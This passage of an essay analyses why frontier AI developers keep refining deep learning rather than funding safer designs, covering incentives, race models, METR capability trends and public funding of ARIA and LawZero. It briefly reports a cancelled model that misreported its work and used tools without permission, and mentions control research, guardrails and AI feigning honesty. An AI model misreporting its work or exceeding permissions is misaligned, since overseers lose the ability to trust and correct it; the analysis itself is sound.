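No frontier developer is listed as a funder of the last three approaches. Even by the highest estimates, those three had 115 people in total, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of 500 for adjusting behaviour through training. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance in safety research, because the 500 include the companies' post-training teams, whose work also makes models more useful to customers. The ranges are also very wide. The estimate for guaranteed safe AI, for example, is 10 to 100 people.

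Data filtering falls in between. Arb Research names a frontier developer as a funder, but its estimate that at most 50 people work on it includes academics. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of their engineers filter data as part of ordinary pretraining.

Spending on safety is the least visible measure of this work. Arb Research gives a figure of £1.3 billion for Google DeepMind in 2024, but this covers the whole laboratory without separating out safety, and it leaves out most of the laboratory's costs, such as the computing for its Gemini models.

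## Why do developers improve the existing method instead of replacing it?

Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on new designs among the 80 they counted, and expected such papers to remain rare. Based on what a company gains from each kind of safety research, they predicted in September 2024 that developers would not become much more motivated to replace deep learning. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to expensive changes within deep learning, such as sparse networks.

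### What a company gains from safety research

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives. A good reputation attracts customers and skilled staff, some research helps a company comply with regulation, and some makes its products more useful. The table gives their assessment of four kinds of research.

| Research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Chatbots offend users less often | Chatbots produce less illegal material, such as hate speech | Models respond much better to requests |
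| Interpretability | Weak with customers, stronger with technical recruits | Helps with rules on explaining decisions, but might bring such rules sooner | Indirect, through a better understanding of networks |
| Reducing power-seeking | Small while the danger lies mostly in the future | Hard to regulate, because much power-seeking is legal | May make agents less capable and less valuable |
| Safety by design | Little public attention | Governments cannot mandate speculative research | Unlikely to improve current or near-future products |

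Training on human feedback began as safety research and spread because it made better products. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Training on people's ratings makes it answer instead, which customers notice at once, and also makes it less likely to insult them. Even within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on techniques that are ready to use. Debate between copies of a model attracts less effort because it may need years of research before it is ready.

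A new design offers a company much less than improving the existing method does. As long as larger models and more computing power keep producing better results, an alternative is unlikely to improve the next product, and a demonstrably safe system may at first be simpler and less capable. Regulators can require a company to test its model, but they can't make researchers discover a safe design. If one worked, governments might eventually require companies to use it.

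The match between these incentives and the paper counts is only weak evidence, because the researchers already had the counts when they described the incentives. Interpretability also fits the incentives badly, since it was the second-largest category although its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history, so a company's convictions can also influence its research. All three companies they studied began with reducing large-scale risks as an important aim, but the researchers warn that companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rise.

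Later events are a better test of how incentives affect developers, and they roughly match what we would expect. Research on control, which adds protection around an existing model, had spread to all three companies by the end of 2025, while reviewers found no frontier developer that was funding guaranteed safe AI or Scientist AI.

### A good bet for society can be a bad one for a company

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible company could turn down research that society needs. Suppose a new design costs 10 to develop and has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, it is worth 1,000 to society, and the developer keeps 2 per cent of that as profit. The expected value to society is

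$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100,$$

which is ten times the cost. The expected value to the developer is

$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 2,$$

so the developer would lose 8 on average and declines. In general, if $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value to society, $s$ the developer's share and $c$ the cost, the project pays for the developer only if

$$p\,s\,V > c.$$

With these figures, the developer breaks even when it keeps 10 per cent.

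A developer could capture only a small share of the value of a safer design. Most of that value comes from preventing disasters, and many of the people spared would never have bought anything from the company. Competitors can copy a published design, and a developer who wants the design to make the world safer should want them to. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so if a disaster would cost society a hundred times the company's value, preventing it saves the company at most a hundredth of the damage.

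Now suppose the company could spend the same 10 on improving its existing method. The improvement has an 80 per cent chance of working and would be worth 50 to society if it did. The company would keep 40 per cent of that value, because the improvement goes straight into its product, so it expects to receive 16 and make a profit of 6. Society can expect to gain 40 for a cost of 10, a net benefit of 30. The company has chosen a worthwhile project, which may well be a safety project, over a new design with a net benefit of 90.

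Delay makes the new design even less attractive. If a developer wants a return of 30 per cent a year, a reward that comes after five years is worth about 27 per cent of its size to them today. The developer would then have to keep about 37 per cent of the social value to break even, instead of 10 per cent.

Commercial pressure of this kind shows in what companies choose to build. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, quotes Bengio as saying that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck". A stock market listing may add to this pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. But a listing also raises money that could pay for long-term research, so its effect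 depends on what shareholders will tolerate.

### What a developer gives up

The safety measures that researchers have tried vary enormously in how much usefulness, money or time a developer must give up to use them. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data adds almost nothing to the cost of training, while a sparse network needs at least 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one. Developers have started to filter data for models they release, but OpenAI's sparse networks remain small research models. A company will almost certainly reject a measure that multiplies its computing a hundredfold, though it may also pass over one that adds very little.

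Replacing a method also makes some existing assets less useful. A frontier developer has software, data and staff suited to large language models, as well as trained models that it can keep improving. It can't recover the money it has already spent, so that money should not affect its decision. But these assets make the next improvement to the old method cheap, and a new method has to compete with that improvement.

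How much existing work a developer would have to abandon depends on the design. To build Scientist AI, a developer could reuse current architectures and much of the same data, but would have to train a new model. Doing so at frontier scale would cost billions of dollars, according to the summary of Bengio's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A developer who switched to brain emulation could reuse much less.

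### What customers can see

Customers could in principle reward a company for a safer design, but only if they can recognise one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers would pay $6 extra for a safer system, but only a third of the companies that claim to sell one are telling the truth. If customers can't tell which companies those are, they will pay only $2 extra. A company whose safer design costs $4 more to provide then loses $2 on each sale, while a company that falsely makes the same claim gains $2. The honest company has a reason to stop offering the safer design, and if it does, an even smaller share of the claims will be true.

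Independent tests should help, but Delaney and colleagues warn that a company may prefer an evaluation its model is likely to pass, and that outside testers who want the company's business may have a reason to make their tests easier. A safer design also mainly offers safety in situations that nobody tested, which is the hardest thing to show a buyer.

Customers can judge some kinds of safety themselves. A business soon notices if an agent lies about having finished a job or uses services without permission. Delaney and colleagues also note that the safety benefit may be large enough for a company to prefer a less capable system. This seems most likely where a buyer cannot use an unreliable system at all, such as for controlling a surgical robot. A safe design could start in a market like this and improve there, but it would then have to catch up with general-purpose models that had also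 been improving.

### A race with a narrow lead

Competition can make a developer give up safety even if everyone who works there values it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race. Each team has a skill level $x$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $x - s$ finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability $s$.

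Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$. This is better for it than losing whenever

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \qquad \text{that is, whenever } s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

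The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above $\Delta/e$ without tempting its rival to overtake it. If the lead is 0.1 and the teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster ($e = 1$), the winner's AI has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If the teams cared much less about losing ($e = 0.2$), the same lead would allow a 50 per cent chance.

More competitors make the race more dangerous because the leading team's advantage tends to be smaller. If skills are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. When enmity between teams is at its highest, the average probability of safety also halves. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities. AI companies have a good idea of their rivals' abilities because independent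 testers publish scores for nearly every major model.

The model exaggerates by having one finish line and one winner, while real companies release several AI models a year and can lose customers after a bad one. In it, safety also always slows development, which some proponents of new designs deny. But people in the industry describe their situation in similar terms. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development deliberately. Critics objected that the industry could in theory stop the work itself, but in this model a company that stopped alone would lose to a less careful one.

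### How fast the rest of the field moves

The price of a delay depends on how much competitors improve in the meantime. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR found in November 2026 that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. If a company stands still for $t$ months while others continue at this rate, the others' time horizon grows by a factor of

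$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

For six weeks, the factor is about 1.3, so competitors' models could handle tasks about 30 per cent longer. For two years, which would be quick for developing and scaling up a new kind of AI, it is about 100. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, but a company deciding today has to take the possibility seriously.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

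A bigger uncertainty is whether results on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google, both at an 80 per cent success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts implied. If he is right, a company that delays loses less real usefulness than the formula suggests. It may still lose customers and investors, who also follow benchmarks.

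AI now speeds up its own development too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress at roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. The uncertainty ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

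A company could use its current models to help develop a new design, so this acceleration does not necessarily favour the old method. But Bengio asks companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation, because it might only be pretending to be honest. A developer who took this advice would give up some of the help its competitors were using, which would put a cautious redesign at a further disadvantage.

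### Who would gamble on a new design?

Bengio thinks the leading companies keep improving the existing method because of fierce competition, not bad intentions. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that, judging by his discussions with people inside these companies, they are so focused on short-term survival that they put all their attention into "small incremental changes to the current recipe". He does not think a lack of money stops them from trying another recipe, but doing so would also take people and code.

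Wiblin doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because companies would then have an obvious reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that companies did not really understand the idea, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. That explanation weakened in July 2026, when he and his colleagues published their argument. But five months is a short time for a company to change direction, and they included no experiments with the argument.

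Wiblin also suggested that a company that is far behind might be more willing to experiment. A leader that moves 20 per cent of its staff to a new design may fall behind its main competitor if the design fails, while a company that is already behind has less to lose. Suppose that only the winner makes much money, and that a new design would give any company a 10 per cent chance of winning. Switching would be a bad choice for a leader that already has a 50 per cent chance, but a good one for a company with a 2 per cent chance (again, these numbers are invented).

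Bengio called the idea plausible, but neither of them named a likely company. A company far behind may be unable to raise billions of dollars for an untested method. It would also choose a new design for its chance of overtaking the leaders, so it would help safety by design only if the safer system were also the more capable one. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the trailing team catches up by taking more risk.

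LawZero argues that accuracy and safety go together in Scientist AI, and Bengio adds that a model that learns cause and effect should perform better in unfamiliar situations, where current networks often fail. If the finished system confirms these claims, a company's interests would conflict little with society's, and the first company to build it would gain an advantage. But until someone compares a trained Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size, companies have to treat that advantage as one more uncertain benefit.

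### Two companies that held back

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers accepted delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision and for earlier pauses over similar concerns, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

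OpenAI's decision is evidence against the view that competition makes companies release whatever they have. It is weaker evidence that they will pay for safety their customers can't see, because an agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI responded by working on the safety of later models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither company statements nor press reports suggest that the newer model is a different kind of system. OpenAI found the fault by testing a finished model, so the decision showed that its existing procedure worked in this case, but that procedure still has all the limits of testing.

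Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off work on advancing its models, many of them to alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

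Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pretence after such a public statement. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule, because those people would otherwise have been improving the company's products.

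Both decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of weeks or months, but not that it will accept a redesign, which would take longer and might fail. A company could also comply with all of Amodei's proposals for legislation and still train its models as it does now. The proposals cover risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of progress in general. The slower pace would give companies time to try a different design, but Anthropic has announced other uses for that time.

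### Why developers think the current method can be made safe

Developers also have arguments for improving the existing method. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, the risk depends on choices such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. An earlier essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

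Amodei also thinks that a leading company can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice and other companies copy it because they want the same recruits and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He doesn't make this point himself, but such a race favours improving the current method, because a competitor can add a new monitor to its existing models within months but would have to start again to copy a new design.

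Improving the current method also lets researchers test their ideas on the systems that people use. The models that might help with a cyberattack this year are large neural networks, and better safeguards for them reduce a danger that already exists. A replacement would not reduce that danger until it was ready, and it would have undiscovered faults of its own.

A commenter on the pretraining delay used rough numbers to argue for staying in the race. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when your company leads and 60 per cent when a competitor does, stopping alone makes the world less safe. The reasoning is valid if the estimates are right, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and then none stops. Bengio told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition", a failure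 to consider thoughts that threaten one's self-image, and said he had thought about his own AI research in the same way.

The argument also depends on whether the current method can be made safe enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's proposals, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. OpenAI has a large safety staff, yet it found that a more capable model it had trained, since cancelled, had become less honest. This is a reason for doubt, though the fact that OpenAI noticed the problem is also a reason for some confidence.

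Even if the developers are right to keep improving their present models, they could test alternatives at the same time. LawZero wants to train small models with its new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. Such a test can change the calculation for a company. In the first invented example, the developer would receive 20 if the new design worked, but paying 10 for a one-in-ten chance of this was a bad bet. Suppose a small experiment could reveal in advance whether the design would work. The developer would then pay the 10 only in the one case in ten where it succeeds, and its expected profit would be

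$$0.1 \times (20 - 10) - t = 1 - t,$$

where $t$ is the cost of the experiment. Any experiment that costs less than 1 would be worth paying for, even though the developer still keeps only 2 per cent of the benefit. Real experiments are less conclusive, because a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a company would pay correspondingly less for them.

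## What can outside funders do?

A government or a charity can pay for research that would lose a company money, because it does not have to earn the cost back. In the earlier invented example, a new design cost 10 and had a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000 to society, but the developer could expect to receive only 2. A funder that counts the benefit to everyone would expect a benefit of 100 from spending 10. A grant of 8 would be enough for the developer to break even.

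A grant makes a difference only if nobody else would have paid for the same work. Let $q$ be the probability that somebody would have done so anyway, in time to matter. If the research succeeds with probability $p$ and is then worth $V$ to society, the expected benefit of the grant is

$$p\,V\,(1-q).$$

In the example, $pV$ is 100. For better training on human ratings, which companies need for their products, $q$ might be 0.95, so the benefit would be 5, or half the cost. For a design that no developer wants, $q$ might be 0.1 and the benefit 90. This favours funding research such as guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI. Arb Research found no frontier developer among the funders of either.

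Outside funders can also back several designs at once, while a company usually builds its products on one. If ten designs each have a 10 per cent chance of working, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The designs have different requirements. A gatekeeper, for example, needs a good world model, while Scientist AI needs a training method that produces an honest predictor, so one could fail even if the other works.

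### ARIA's £59m programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious, high-risk research, has made the largest public investment in guaranteed safe AI. It put £59m into Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple designed around a gatekeeper. The original plan, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build political agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

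Researchers would first create tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A separate organisation would develop AI that could use these tools, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give a single non-profit £18m, almost a third of the budget, for the machine learning work. It asked for strong governance and security, and began by funding up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

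Late in 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18m to the tools. It then dropped the planned second phase of applications, which would have funded more work on physical systems, but let first-phase projects finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where guarantees would be useful. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director. Her new plan followed in May 2026.

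| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models and proofs | One of three parts | The main part, with a larger budget |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecoms and others | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Intended effect | Agreement to run powerful AI behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack or disrupt |

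The programme now invites teams to build important software components with machine-checked proofs of their security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The programme ends in December 2027, so the building teams have little time.

### Was the change a failure?

ARIA gave two reasons for the change. One was that the pace of AI progress had "exceeded our original projections". The programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. This would have been most attractive if developers had kept their strongest models from the public because they considered them too dangerous, as ARIA had thought they might. Instead, developers offered very capable models to the public, so customers had less reason to wait for a gatekeeper.

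The other reason was political. Ammann writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". A British research agency could try to show governments that gatekeepers work, but it could not make them agree to require gatekeepers.

The programme failed at its original aim. No frontier developer runs its main models behind a gatekeeper of this kind, and ARIA has stopped trying to make that happen. But we can learn little from this about whether the idea is technically sound, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before funding anyone to do it.

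Moving the money was still sensible. An organisation given the £18m would have spent much of the programme adapting AI models to write proofs, which general-purpose models learned to do well in the meantime. Better tools can be used with whichever model is strongest. It also helped that ARIA had paid for proposals before committing the £18m, so cancelling the original plan lost only a few months of work by a few teams.

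However, the case for public money is weaker under the new plan. Banks, cloud companies and armies already pay for secure software, so $q$ is higher for cybersecurity than it was for gatekeepers. The best counterargument is that the tools will be open source by default, and a company has little reason to build tools that its competitors can use for free, even if the whole industry would benefit.

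The programme also depends more on the AI it was meant to offer an alternative to. People will use AI to help write specifications as well as proofs, and mistakes are harder to catch in specifications than in proofs. Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### From charity to C$300m of public money

LawZero's funding has moved from a small research budget towards a much larger attempt to build a working system. The nonprofit started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly US$30m. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) names the donors as the philanthropic organisations Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025),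 Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months and named governments as possible later backers.

In August 2025, a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms helped bring LawZero's total funding above US$35m (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). By February 2026, LawZero had a letter of intent from the Canadian government and planned to grow to more than 200 staff, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. That month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation.

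On 16 September 2026 the two governments announced the money, with a headline figure of C$300m, which is a maximum according to LawZero's press release (2026). If Bengio's estimate was right, LawZero's launch money would have run out around December, about three months after the announcement.

LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), the computers will be in Canada, provided through a partnership with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The governments do not seem to have published how they will divide the cost, when they will pay, or what LawZero must achieve to get the full amount. These terms matter because making payment depend on releasing a product by a certain date could push LawZero into the kind of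 hurry it was set up to avoid. Requiring a convincing result from a small model before payment would protect taxpayers.

LawZero is a non-profit partly to protect it from market and government pressure. But if it receives the full C$300m, two governments will have supplied about 86 per cent of its known funding. Those governments also want more than safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's own AI capacity and help build AI "on Canadian terms". The alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February is meant to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and bring economic benefits, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

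These aims fit LawZero's work for now, since a country that wants its own AI can choose a safer kind. They could conflict later, for instance if turning a finished predictor into an agent proved more profitable. Bengio seems aware of the problem. He told Fortune (2026) that LawZero's board would help decide whom to work with and how to share the results, so that the technology does not become "a tool of domination".

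### Is computing power or know-how the tighter limit?

The commitment is worth a little over US$200m, while training Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions, according to the summary of Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, Bengio wrote that LawZero had "a plan to secure billions more".

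The training run may account for only part of those billions. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a run of that size would just reach the law's threshold.

We can roughly convert that figure into money. Suppose a processor performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a widely used data-centre chip, and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of $10^{26}$ operations then takes

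$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 70 \text{ million processor-hours},$$

or about $140m. LawZero could almost afford this. If it employed 200 people for three years at C$200,000 each (an invented figure), it would spend C$120m of the commitment on staff and have C$180m left, or about US$130m.

But a single run would not give LawZero a frontier model. Frontier developers use unpublished methods that they have refined through many earlier experiments. If those methods made training five times as efficient as the best publicly known ones (again, an invented figure), LawZero would need five times as much computing for the same result, which would cost $700m. It would also have to pay for failed runs, experiments to choose a design, and later training. A total in the billions is therefore plausible, even if no single run costs that much.

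Know-how and computing power can therefore partly replace each other. An organisation with less know-how has to buy more computing, and one with little computing learns more slowly because it can run fewer experiments. LawZero currently seems to be limited more by know-how, since it has published no results from even a small trained predictor, though it can afford to train many. If small predictors worked, computing power would become the main obstacle.

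LawZero can reuse much of current machine learning to build Scientist AI, but not what the frontier companies keep secret. Employees who leave those companies take much of that knowledge with them. In an open letter, Bengio asks employees who put safety first to leave, and says LawZero lacks time and people like them. He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources for doing good. If many of the most careful employees leave, the companies' own models may become less safe before any alternative is ready. Bengio answers that safety teams are not slowing the race enough to justify staying, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Whether he is right depends on the employee's job. Someone who can delay a dangerous release probably does more good by staying, while someone who makes training runs more efficient does little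 for safety there and would be very valuable to LawZero.

Several governments together could provide far more money than LawZero has. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal for countries outside the United States and China, estimates that they could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling existing, planned or attainable computing power. Keeping up after that would probably require much more investment. The proposal also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two, but this overstates the available talent because it includes people who already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

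A non-profit that tries to raise billions by itself may end up changing its structure to attract investors. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* reports that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab, meant as a counterweight to Google. It could not raise the billions it needed for training, so it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. Public money may let Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, avoid this, but only if governments keep paying as its costs grow.

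### Smaller grants

Most ideas don't need a frontier model at the start. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8m (about £1m), access to computing power, and introductions to investors who might pay to turn the results into products. Bengio is one of its advisers, according to the Government of Canada (2025). BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the project was worth about C$29m when it began, including C$1m from Canada's safety institute.

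A grant of this size can pay a few researchers for several years, or cover the training of small models like those used to study data filtering. That would be enough to test whether a predictor trained with LawZero's method separates facts from claims better than an ordinary model of the same size. But the project covers alignment in general, so much of its money may go to improving current models.

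In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, together with Open Philanthropy, set up a narrower $20m programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on machine-learning systems with safety guarantees. It announced the first $10.9m of awards that autumn. Such grants mainly produce papers, methods and trained researchers.

DARPA, the US defence agency that funded the verified helicopter software, pays for demonstrations as well as papers. The helicopter project is the clearest success of public funding in this area, and Kathleen Fisher, who started it, now runs ARIA. But nobody could plan to apply the method widely until about a decade later, when AI that writes proofs arrived.

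### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize costs a funder little if nobody succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1m for a car that could drive itself across a desert course, and kept the money because no entrant came close to finishing. A year later five vehicles completed a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2m.

DARPA used the same approach for its AI Cyber Challenge, which offered $29.5m in prizes for systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the entrants found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest worked because the judges could check every answer.

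Writing the rules for a safe AI prize is much harder. Contestants will optimise for whatever the judges measure, and a safer design is supposed to help most in situations that no judge has tested. A prize for a narrower result would be easier to judge, such as a predictor whose answers stay honest when its training data contains planted falsehoods. Prizes also suit cheap research better than expensive research. If ten equally good teams compete for $20m, each can expect to win $2m on average and has no financial reason to spend more than that, but $2m would not pay for a large model.

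In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets certain conditions. The developer in the earlier example would receive 20 if its design worked, but needs 100 to break even, because the design works only one time in ten. A government could promise to buy 80 worth of the finished product. Its expected cost would be

$$0.1 \times 80 = 8,$$

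the same as the grant that would have let the developer break even. The difference is that the government pays nothing if the design fails, and the developer has to find the 10 in advance. This suits a large company better than a small laboratory.

In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5bn to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that ten years later, manufacturers had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had been immunised. The donors could specify which disease a vaccine had to prevent, and trials could show whether it did.

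No government appears to have made a similar commitment for AI that is safe by design. A government could start with products whose conditions for purchase are easy to state, such as firewalls for power stations that come with a machine-checked proof. A promise to buy "safe general-purpose AI" would be nearly worthless, because neither side could say what would count. A guardrail falls between these cases, because a buyer could test how often it blocks an agent's harmful and harmless actions, but could not test it against every plan that a clever agent might find.

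### How the money could fail to help

The most obvious risk is that a safer design arrives too late. Progress elsewhere overtook ARIA's original plan in less than two years. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and will then have to show that they still work at a much larger scale. Funders can reduce this risk by starting with components that are useful before the whole design is ready. For example, the first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents. The guardrail doesn't need all of an agent's abilities, but it has to understand the agent's plans well enough to predict their effects, which becomes harder as agents improve.

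Outside money can also make AI more capable without making it safer. ARIA's tools could have this effect, because a developer can use automatic proof-checking to reward a model for correct code and so train it to program better. Any developer is free to use open-source tools this way. If LawZero's method improves reasoning in unfamiliar situations, competitors may copy the training objective and leave out the guardrail.

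Funders could ask researchers to keep some results private, but then outsiders couldn't check the safety argument and careful developers couldn't adopt the design. It makes more sense to publish work that mainly helps defenders, such as a verified firewall, than instructions for building a more capable agent. Scientist AI is harder to classify, because the same predictor could serve as a guardrail or as the core of an agent.

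Finally, a design may work and still go unused. Leaders of the major companies have told Bengio that they share many of his concerns, but competition pushes them to keep building more capable agents. Outside funding can pay for the research without changing that pressure. It also undoes some of the benefit of backing many designs, because they may all fail for the same reason. If the chance that developers would adopt any of them is 30 per cent (another invented figure), the 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten designs works becomes

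$$0.3 \times 0.65 \approx 0.2,$$

and funding ten more designs would raise it only to about 0.26. Doubling the chance of adoption would raise it to 0.39.

A guardrail could avoid part of this problem, because a bank or hospital that uses an AI agent could install one without waiting for the agent's developer to change how it trains models. The developer would still have to give the guardrail access to each action before the agent takes it. Funders could pay for trials with such customers and for connecting guardrails to existing agents. This may do more to get safer systems used than inventing a new kind of AI would.

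## What can governments require?

A government can order a company to filter its training data or publish a safety plan, but it can't usefully order a company to use a design that nobody has invented. Officials who want a safer design can wait until one exists and then require it, or they can set a demanding target and let companies work out how to meet it. American governments have tried both approaches with carmakers.

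### Clean cars that did not exist yet

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require smog-reducing devices on new cars. The county's lawyers told him that such a rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). This gave carmakers a reason not to perfect one, since a working device could be required by law and add to their costs. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, they settled that year, so no court ruled on the accusation. A law that required AI developers to use the safest available design would create a similar incentive, because a developer that showed that a safer design was practical would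 then have to pay for it.

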